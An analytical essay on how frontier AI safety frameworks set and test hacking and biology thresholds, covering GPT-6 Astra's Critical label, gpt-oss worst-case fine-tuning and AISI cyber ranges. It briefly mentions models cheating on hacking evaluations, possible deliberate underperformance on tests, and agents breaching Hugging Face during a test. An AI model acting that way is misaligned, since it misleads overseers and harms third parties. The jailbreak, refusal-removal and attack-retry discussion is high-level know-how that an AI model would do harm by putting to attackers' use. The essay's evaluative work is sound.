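Google's baseline excludes generative AI but has no date, so it expands to include a cheaper laboratory instrument or a better published method from 2026, but never a chatbot. Anthropic also once had a dated baseline. Its 2024 threshold for weapons, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces, compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023. The imagined attacker had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge. A tester could design an experiment from that description, whereas CB-1 specifies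 no date, budget or time limit.

A fixed baseline keeps rivals' models from affecting the label a company assigns, but they can still affect the safeguards it applies afterward. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers whether another public model has reached the same level with weaker protections. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer has already released a comparably dangerous system, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, though it promises to remain more protective than that developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could allow standards to weaken across the industry.

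OpenAI's High threshold for hacking refers to "existing bottlenecks" and "reasonably hardened targets", again without a date, and both will change. If companies use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, a target that was reasonably well defended in 2025 may count as neglected by 2028. A model with unchanged abilities could then drop below the High threshold, or its developer could at least argue that it had.

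### Ability and consequences

Anterola and colleagues call OpenAI's thresholds for hacking capability-based because an assessor looks at what the model can do. Google's threshold is outcome-based because the assessor has to judge whether the model would lead to severe additional expected harm. Expected harm is the number of attacks multiplied by their chance of success and the damage per success.

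OpenAI names two routes to High. One is automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations. For example, a model that can find such vulnerabilities in ordinary business software and write working attacks on them overnight, without human help, is High as soon as testers have seen it do this reliably.

For Google's threshold, the assessor also has to work out what criminals would gain. An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, from the first break-in to collecting the ransom. If criminals can already break in nine times out of ten, a perfect break-in tool raises their overall success rate by a ninth at most. A shortage of people to negotiate ransoms and launder the money may also keep them from attempting many more attacks. Defenders may also run the same model on their own software first. Google cites automated defence as one reason for not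 recommending tighter security for models at this level. If enough of this is true, the model meets OpenAI's High threshold but not Google's threshold.

The reverse can also happen. A model that makes thousands of moderately skilled hackers five times faster, but needs a person to direct every step, could add severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes this case as a weakness of the High threshold, arguing that the threshold requires automation. That reading is a little too strict, because OpenAI's wording covers models that remove bottlenecks "including by" automating operations, which leaves room for other ways. But both of the ways it names involve automation, so testers are most likely to look for that.

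Testers can check capability-based wording more directly, by setting the model a task and seeing whether it succeeds, and an outsider with the same access can repeat the test. Outcome-based wording is closer to what people care about, but two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. They could not settle the disagreement by watching crime figures either. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $5 billion caused by one model would be too small to detect within that range. Reported losses are more precise but cover only a fraction of the total. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in 2024.

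A company that defines a threshold by capability still has to judge the consequences of that capability when it writes the threshold. OpenAI chose automated attacks because they could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. That is plausible, but OpenAI does not quantify these effects, so a reader cannot tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

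### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal thresholds for catastrophic risk are much lower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier AI, both set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 300 people would exceed the threshold in both states but fall well below OpenAI's. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

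The financial figures are harder to compare because California counts the damage from a single incident, while OpenAI's definition does not specify whether damage from separate attacks adds up. A thousand ransomware attacks costing $200 million each would do $200 billion of damage. That would meet OpenAI's definition if the company combines the damage, but each attack would be far below California's $1 billion. Whether OpenAI combines the damage matters for its High threshold for hacking, which is largely about scale. If it counts each attack separately, a single attack would have to do damage equal to a large share of what all cybercrime now costs in a year to meet the definition.

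OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses figures close to the legal ones. The systemic risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Yet Tier 2 for biology has the same wording as the High threshold, which OpenAI wrote with thousands of casualties in mind. OpenAI kept the same capability threshold even though it lowered the severity line to a twentieth or less of its earlier level.

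This may be justified for biology, since a novice who can make a known pathogen might kill fifty people or several thousand. It is harder to justify for hacking. Tier 1 covers models that give material technical help to active operations using known methods, and OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Such a campaign could conceivably cause $1 billion in damage, even though the model would be in the lowest tier.

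Google's thresholds do not quantify "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the research institute GovAI, notes that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in whether the harm is significant or severe, and that Google does not explain the difference. A model that could help someone kill sixty people might belong at either level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate. All of them scored below 25%, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. OpenAI specifies the size of the harm, but not how likely it would have to be before the risk became unacceptable.

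### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes linking capability thresholds to risk thresholds, which limit the size and likelihood of harm together. Under a risk threshold, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. American aviation rules set such a limit, allowing a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

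Under the proposal, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then trace the paths by which a model could lead to harm. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which they estimate the risk would exceed the limit, and the required response is the set of safeguards they estimate would bring it back down. The company then bases its decisions mainly on tests of what its models can do. American nuclear regulators similarly use limits on risk to work out which safety measures are adequate.

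Suppose a regulator accepts an added chance of at most one in a thousand per year of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. If there are ten serious attempts a year, as assumed earlier, and every weapon made is used and kills that many, the model could enable no more than one novice in ten thousand to make a weapon. If there are a hundred attempts a year, the limit falls to one in a hundred thousand. Nobody knows the true number of attempts, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

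Because of this kind of uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues would not base release decisions directly on risk estimates. They also worry that a company required to keep its estimated risk below a limit will be tempted to produce low estimates. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how to weigh possible deaths against the benefits of a general-purpose technology. They would have risk thresholds inform but not determine capability thresholds, and would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates improve.

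They argue that setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. A risk threshold also puts biological and hacking risks on the same scale, so a company can see where more safety work would do the most good. These are good reasons to set risk thresholds even with poor data. Using risk estimates to set a threshold rather than to judge a release doesn't make them more accurate, but it lets outsiders examine them before the company has a finished model it wants to sell. The main danger is that a capability threshold derived from a formula may look more precise than the guesses behind it.

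Anterola and colleagues tried a version of this in 2026 to find minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For hacking, they built a model that estimates the expected harm per year from a given level of ability. They chose illustrative values for the attack volumes and success rates, and want to replace them with expert estimates and incident data. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to support a number.

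## Whether the label belongs to the model or to the deployed system

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic assess models against their thresholds as if the models had no added safeguards, but most customers never use them in that state. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the label Critical for hacking, the highest level in its framework, and began releasing the model two days later. In its default form, Astra completed only 2.4% of the test tasks that required a working demonstration of an attack. The right label therefore depends on whether it is meant to describe the model or the deployed product.

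### Three things a label can describe

A label can describe the model without safeguards, meaning everything it can do for a user who faces no refusals, filters or monitoring. Someone who stole the weights would have something close to this. Developers train refusals into the weights, so testers can't just switch them off. Testers instead use a variant trained not to refuse, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only", or adjust the scores to account for refusals.

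A label can also describe the model with safeguards, but then it matters which safeguards are on. A copy of the model's weights includes its refusals but not the filters, which are separate programs on the company's servers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes a test of refusals alone. OpenAI sent Astra hacking requests written as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI created the prompts by attacking earlier models. Because the filters were off, the 8.5% of requests that succeeded don't show how much a customer could obtain.

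Third, the label could belong to the deployed system under a particular release condition, which includes the model, its safeguards and tools, and the rules about who gets access. One model usually becomes several such systems. Most Astra users get the default version, accounts that OpenAI considers risky get one that refuses more, and vetted security specialists can apply for Daybreak Blue, which permits more defensive work. With Daybreak Blue, Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% for attack demonstrations and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated break-ins, which companies use to test their own defences. Vetted users still face restrictions, and Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests.

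### From two scores to two judgments

Under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI scored a model before and after mitigation. Both scores used the same scale, so a reader could see when safeguards had lowered a model's score, for example from high to medium.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI abandoned what it called the "flawed approach" of repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model. It didn't explain the flaw, but one problem is that the tests use fixed questions. A model that refuses to answer them scores low even if it knows the answers, but an attacker can reword a question the model refuses.

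Astra's score on one biology test depends heavily on how refusals are counted. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI recorded a score of 63%, which makes the safeguards look effective because it is below the 80% OpenAI treats as a sign that a model may be High. Counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 90%, but this assumes that Astra knew every answer it withheld. Neither score shows how many of those answers a persistent user could have obtained.

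Since 2025, OpenAI has judged a model and its planned release separately. Staff first compile the test results in a Capabilities Report, and an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A Safeguards Report on the planned release then lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, and assesses how well they work and what risk remains. The evidence can include how much effort expert attackers needed to find a jailbreak, how quickly staff fixed one they knew about, and how many accounts a tester could open without detection. The committee can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

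This arrangement keeps a dangerous ability visible however good the safeguards are, and it lets OpenAI judge the safeguards by how well they withstand people trying to defeat them. But the public no longer gets a second score. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for what is sufficient. Two Critical models could therefore have very different residual risks yet receive the same label and verdict. OpenAI also keeps the full Safeguards Report internal and publishes only a summary. The summary sensibly leaves out details attackers could use, but outsiders then have to take much of the final judgment on trust.

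### How a change in access reopens the assessment

A Safeguards Report applies only to the kind of release it describes. OpenAI requires a new assessment when deployment conditions change so significantly that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply, such as when it enables fine-tuning or releases the weights. Fine-tuning is further training, often on a customer's own data. It may weaken a model's refusals, but a company that offers it on its own servers can still monitor accounts and close them. Once the company releases the weights, it loses that control and can't take the model back.

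The capability finding can also depend on how the model will be released, so even a label for the model without safeguards assumes a release condition. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should match their methods to the access that attackers will have. This includes fine-tuning the model if the company plans to release its weights, as OpenAI did in its study of its gpt-oss models. Suppose a model answers few advanced biology questions even with its refusals removed, but answers many after a week of extra training on laboratory manuals. It might reach the High threshold if released as a download, but not if offered only through an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning.

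New products can also change what a model makes possible. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that keeps working while its user is asleep can do things that the same model can't do in a chat window.

### Combining ability and access in one estimate

Anterola and colleagues put the model and its release condition into a single estimate. For each type of cybercrime, they calculate the expected harm per year as

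H = N × P × h × s

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, h is the damage per success, and s is an exposure factor for the release condition. The exposure factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public interface. A factor of 0.1 means that a tenth of that harm remains.

They apply the formula to the extra attempts that criminals would make with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, if it had a public interface. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. If 12% of the extra 16 million attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year.

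The estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, is $12 billion in added harm. It is based on three assumptions: 5,000 extra attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million in damage per success. The 60% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten runs. Across ten types of crime, the estimated added harm is $67.9 billion a year.

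The table shows how the estimate changes with the release condition.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's own staff only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

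The factor for vetted access varies so widely because Anterola and colleagues assume that identity checks stop nearly all petty criminals but that a government's hackers can pose as legitimate customers.

The central estimate of added harm under public access is $67.9 billion a year. Keeping that harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to less than 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, of its level under public access.

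The numbers for each type of crime and the exposure factors are mostly the researchers' own starting assumptions. They chose baseline figures for the ten types of crime that add up to the estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime. At the low end of that estimate's range, public access would add about $14 billion in harm and the permitted exposure would be about 7%. At the high end, the added harm would be about $136 billion and the permitted exposure about 0.7%. The favourable result for vetted access is just as uncertain, because the added harm would pass $1 billion if the true exposure factors were a little over three times as high as assumed.

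The $1 billion line is also a poor match for the estimate, because it is the single-incident limit in California's SB 53, whereas $67.9 billion is an annual total. About 73% of that total comes from low-skill, high-volume crime. If nearly two million phishing victims lost $10,000 each, the harm would be serious, but each theft would fall far below the limit. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference.

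Another problem is that the estimate depends surprisingly little on how the model performs in the network test. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the total is still $49.9 billion, because the assumed growth in phishing and other low-skill crime doesn't depend on that test. By this estimate, even a much weaker model would have to be restricted to vetted users. Either the assumptions about low-skill crime are too pessimistic, or $1 billion a year is too low a limit for it. The estimate also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders, though about $18 billion would remain even if that help offset all the added low-skill crime.

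Anterola and colleagues' breakdown of the exposure factor is more useful than the totals. They multiply the share of attackers who get access, the share of the model's ability those attackers can still use, the speed at which they can use it, and the share of misuse that monitoring misses. They then add leakage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of attackers pass the identity checks, the safeguards leave them half of the model's ability at full speed, and monitoring misses 20% of misuse. The product is 1%. If leakage adds another 1%, the total of 2% is over the limit, and stopping the leakage would help as much as perfect refusals.

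OpenAI tested Astra on attack demonstrations to check whether it was useful for legitimate security work. The default version completed 2.4% of them and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Putting those results into this formula would suggest that the safeguards leave about 2.6% of the ability, but the tests don't show what someone could get by rewording a refused request fifty times.

Anterola and colleagues base the need for stronger safeguards on what a model can do, not on the dollar estimate. A model crosses the lowest threshold they propose if it can complete the whole simulated network attack at least some of the time within a fixed computing budget, whether its developer plans to release it to everyone or to nobody. The developer considers the release condition afterwards, when deciding how much protection the model needs.

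### The Astra designation

OpenAI similarly separated its finding about Astra from its decision about release. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. Although Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) assigned the label and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

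The benchmark results in that announcement came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not from the default version. OpenAI also drew on longer exercises that its experts supervised without advising the model. In one, according to OpenAI, Astra had the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had built an attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox, but the experts found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. In a separate exercise, it took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

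Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the threshold refers to hardened systems, this raises some doubt about whether Astra meets it, although OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened".

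OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and, in the next sentence, the company's first model to reach Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that access began with a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme and was to extend to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and separate filters block users outside the vetted programme from large-scale searches for software flaws and from combining several flaws into one attack.

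OpenAI's position is that the model's ability is Critical and that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. A reader who takes Critical to describe the public product might wrongly conclude that OpenAI released something it considered too dangerous, or that the label means very little. The claim about safeguards is much harder to check than the claim about ability. The April 2025 framework's examples of safeguards are for the High level, and OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. That framework therefore has no Critical standard that outsiders could compare with Astra's safeguards.

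### The case for labelling the model

A model's safeguards can fail quickly even though its abilities haven't changed. During testing, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and it added protections against them. If someone posted a new jailbreak online, a label for the deployed system could become wrong within hours, while a label for the model would still be correct, as it would be if someone stole the weights.

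A model can also cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it, so a label that applied only to released products would come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident shows why OpenAI requires safeguards against a model's own unauthorised actions during development as well as after release.

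Labelling deployed systems would also require many labels. How Astra is monitored for unauthorised actions, for example, depends on the interface a customer uses. The monitoring can stop a task in some interfaces, can only send an alert in others, and doesn't run in one. Each combination of interface, tools and user permissions could need its own assessment, and a small software update could make that assessment outdated.

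A company also has less influence over a label that describes the model itself. If the label described the product with its safeguards, the company could lower the label by training the model to refuse the questions in a known test, even if the model still fully answered slightly different questions.

### The case for labelling the system

How much harm people can do with a system depends heavily on who gets access. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the same model adds more than 400 times as much harm when it is free to download as when only vetted users have it. Their exposure factors are guesses, but even if the true difference were only a tenth as large, a label that left out the release condition would omit much of what determines the risk.

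A label for the model can also understate the danger. A model's weights alone can't run a program or open a web page, and Astra carried out its browser attack with research tools and a team of helper agents. If another company connected a weaker model to better tools, that system might be more dangerous than a stronger model in a plain chat window. OpenAI partly accepts this, since its Critical threshold for hacking refers to a model with tools.

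People who rely on labels often need to know about the deployed system. A hospital manager deciding whether staff may use Astra learns little from the label Critical, because the staff will get the default version. She needs to know how that version behaves and whether an outsider could misuse the hospital's accounts. If every leading developer eventually has a Critical model, the important differences will be in how well each developer controls access.

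These arguments support using the two kinds of assessment for different decisions. The model's label is the better trigger for safeguards, because they are needed from development onward and are still needed if a filter fails. An assessment of the system is the better basis for deciding whether to approve a particular release. OpenAI already makes the decisions in this order, but it publishes a clear label for the first and only a verdict of "sufficient" for the second.

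A more informative second assessment would give measured failure rates for each release condition. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need, including how often identity checks accept the wrong person, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often intruders take over legitimate accounts. Astra's system card reports detailed jailbreak results. Its section on vetted access describes identity checks and mandatory account security but gives no failure rate for either.

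## Testing a model as a determined misuser would use it

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds by what a model could do for a malicious user without safeguards. An ordinary product test can't measure this because its testers ask reasonable questions, accept a refusal and move on after one wrong answer, whereas a determined misuser keeps going. Adversarial elicitation means testing a model with the effort such a misuser would make. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate "the full capability" that the attacker it has in mind could extract.

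### Building a test around an attacker

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is and how the harm would come about. It specifies the attacker's skill, budget and access to the model, which determine how far the testers should go. If the attacker is a biology graduate with a few thousand dollars and an ordinary chatbot account, the testers should give the model a web browser and plenty of time, but they have no reason to retrain it. If the attacker is a well-funded group that can download the weights, the testers should retrain it too. Without a threat model, the testers couldn't decide when to stop, because they could always try another tool.

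Evaluators then take a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, or a refusal-free variant if necessary. They run it at its strongest settings, which for many recent models means letting them reason for longer before they answer. They also give it the best available scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools, stores its notes and lets it work through a task in many steps. In a hacking test, the model might get a command line and the programs that professional security testers use.

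If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the testers also train it further in biology or hacking to see whether that takes it over a capability threshold.

An attacker can also try again after a failure. Testers therefore run each task several times and often report pass@k. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines pass@k as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. Testers also set how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) the model may use in each run. A larger token budget lets the model plan more, try more approaches and correct more of its mistakes.

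OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Someone may build a better scaffold after the release, so OpenAI promises to watch for new methods and reassess its tests as needed. A model might also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. But a score can be too high if the model cheats. A July 2026 entry on AISI's *Blog* reports cheating in all of the institute's hacking evaluations, and finding an answer online isn't evidence that a model can break into a system. A score is a lower bound only if the successes are real, so someone has to check how the model achieved them.

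### Capability tests and safeguard tests

In a capability test, testers switch off a model's safeguards or work around them to find out what it could do without them. In a safeguard test, they leave the safeguards on and measure what gets through when people attack them. Readers can easily mistake a result from one kind of test for a result from the other.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company planned to publish. The version meant for release scored 0% on a set of long-form questions about making a biological threat, because it refused to answer. A version with refusals removed and extra training in biology scored above the 20% that human experts achieved. The release version's score accurately reflected its refusals but would have been badly misleading as a measure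 of what the model knew.

Testers do not always need a refusal-free variant. OpenAI's o3 model refused only 0.7% of the time in the hacking tests, so Wallace and colleagues used the version that customers had. Most of their biology questions looked harmless, such as those about finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and even the safety-trained gpt-oss answered them.

Some tests are designed to measure refusals. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 542 biology questions written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144, so it can't pass by refusing everything. The questions vary in tone and directness, which makes it harder to pass by reacting to alarming words. Marshall and colleagues point out that this kind of test measures whether a model responds, not what it knows. It also measures responses to people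 who simply ask, so testers have to attack the safeguards to learn how well they withstand a persistent attacker. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

A company needs to test both what a model can do and whether its safeguards can be bypassed, because either result alone can be misleading. A jailbreak might get a weak model to explain how to grow a pathogen, but the explanation may be useless. If a very capable model has no known jailbreak, it may become dangerous as soon as someone finds one.

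Testing safeguards loses most of its value when a model's weights can be downloaded, because attackers can run the model without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI tested gpt-oss aggressively for this reason.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the study when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final copy of the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much stronger than the novice in OpenAI's High threshold for biology. The choice makes sense for published weights, because a novice could download a version that a stronger attacker had already modified.

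The researchers first made a variant that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. They then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser, and another in hacking. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The researchers compared both versions mainly with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in both fields. For biology, they also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other companies, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

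The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how that is rarely written down, and did worse than o3 on the other three internal tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had created training material for that weakness. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its gain over the original gpt-oss to its lack of refusals and its use of a browser, so the extra biology training probably contributed fairly little.

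OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and cut some other biology material roughly in half. This doesn't seem to have made the model noticeably worse at biology, since it performed about as well as o4-mini, which was trained without the same cut. An attacker might gain little by putting the material back, but the researchers didn't test this, and they list the omission among the reasons they may have underestimated the model. In October 2026, AISI reported that data filtering worked well for open-weight protein models but that further training could undo its effects.

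Extra training in hacking helped even less. On professional-level puzzles, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, guessed when it should have kept working, and dropped approaches that were going well, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. None of the several other methods the researchers tried raised scores by more than four percentage points.

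Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, but would not substantially advance them. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The comparison with rival models, if anything, overstates how much gpt-oss adds, because the researchers did not retrain the rivals and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. On most tests gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but the conclusion that it was below High also depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High.

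"Worst-case" is also a strong description of a test that used fairly simple scaffolds and small sets of specialised data, which the researchers acknowledge as limitations. Under the rule in OpenAI's own framework, the results are a lower bound on what attackers might eventually do with gpt-oss. The rule matters most for published weights, because the company can't withdraw them and attackers can apply each new method to them.

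The hacking results soon no longer reflected what the most capable models could do. In April 2026, eight months after the gpt-oss release, AISI reported that a model had, for the first time, completed all of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. By August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Both results involved closed models, but in July 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

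Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical even if no single release is a clear leap. They therefore recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

### The 32-step network range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which people or AI models can practise attacks. AISI calls its 32-step range "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, move from machine to machine and take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Unlike a capture-the-flag puzzle, which tests one skill at a time, the range requires the model to carry a long plan through to the end.

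AISI ran all the tests in the table, but the counts come from different dates. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave the April results for two Anthropic models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's initial count for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Later in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a higher count for GPT-5.5 and results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

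| Model | Source and date | Full completions | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI, April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | AISI, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5, initial count | AISI, reported by Axios, May 2026 | 2 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, later count | AISI, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | AISI, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |

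The difference between the two counts for GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much. With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Luck could also explain the rise from three to six for Mythos Preview. But the newer version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts, so the improvement is probably real. It happened between two versions of a model with the same name, so a test result for an early version can be out of date before the company has released anything new.

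Results on the range also depend heavily on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and according to its *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the range with a budget below 30 million. A tester who capped runs at 10 million tokens would have recorded zero completions and might have concluded that none of these models could complete the attack. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the 100 million limit, so even its result is a lower bound on its capability.

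Larger token budgets also improved results in other tests. On its shorter hacking tasks, AISI measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a token cap that made little difference two years ago can now lead testers to greatly underestimate a model's ability.

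AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling. Runs with the 50 million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker needs no special skill to pay for a longer run, so testers have little reason to assume a small budget.

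More tokens help most when a model can check its own work. A hacking agent, for example, can run its attack and see whether it works. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

The range is easier than a real company's network in some important ways. AISI notes that it has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. Completing the range shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access. Anterola and colleagues call the range the best public proxy for this ability but not a direct estimate of how often real crimes would succeed. Six completions out of ten therefore don't imply a 60% chance of success against a company with a competent security team.

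### What a 5% success rate means to an attacker

Suppose a model writes a working attack on a certain program in 5% of attempts. An ordinary user would call it unreliable, since it fails 19 times out of 20. An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. With 45 attempts, it would be about 90%. At $10 an attempt, 20 attempts would cost $200.

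The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. A model that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it the same way next time. A 5% average over many tasks can also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, in which case trying again achieves nothing. Wallace and colleagues allow for related failures by replacing k, the number of attempts, with k^α, where α is below 1 if repeated attempts bring diminishing returns. For example, if α were 0.5, twenty attempts would be worth about four and a half independent ones. The chance of success would drop from 64% to about 20%, and the attacker would need 400 attempts to get back to 64%. The researchers fitted this formula to the gpt-oss results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles.

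Repeated attempts also help less when a failure has consequences. Suppose that each attempt on a live network has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the campaign. The chance of success within twenty attempts is then about 33%, and unlimited attempts would raise it only to about 34%. Wallace and colleagues similarly distinguish between attempts made in private and attempts against a live system. A well-resourced group could search published source code for flaws hundreds of times in private, but that many attempts against a live system would probably be detected.

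The attacker also has to recognise a success. This is easy with a break-in, because the attacker can see whether it worked. But if a model writes twenty procedures for growing a pathogen and one is correct, the attacker may need months in a laboratory to find out which. Taking the most common answer doesn't necessarily help. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer biology questions and vote, and the scores did not improve. The 64% figure is therefore most realistic for an attacker who searches for software flaws in private, and much less so for one who needs help with laboratory work.

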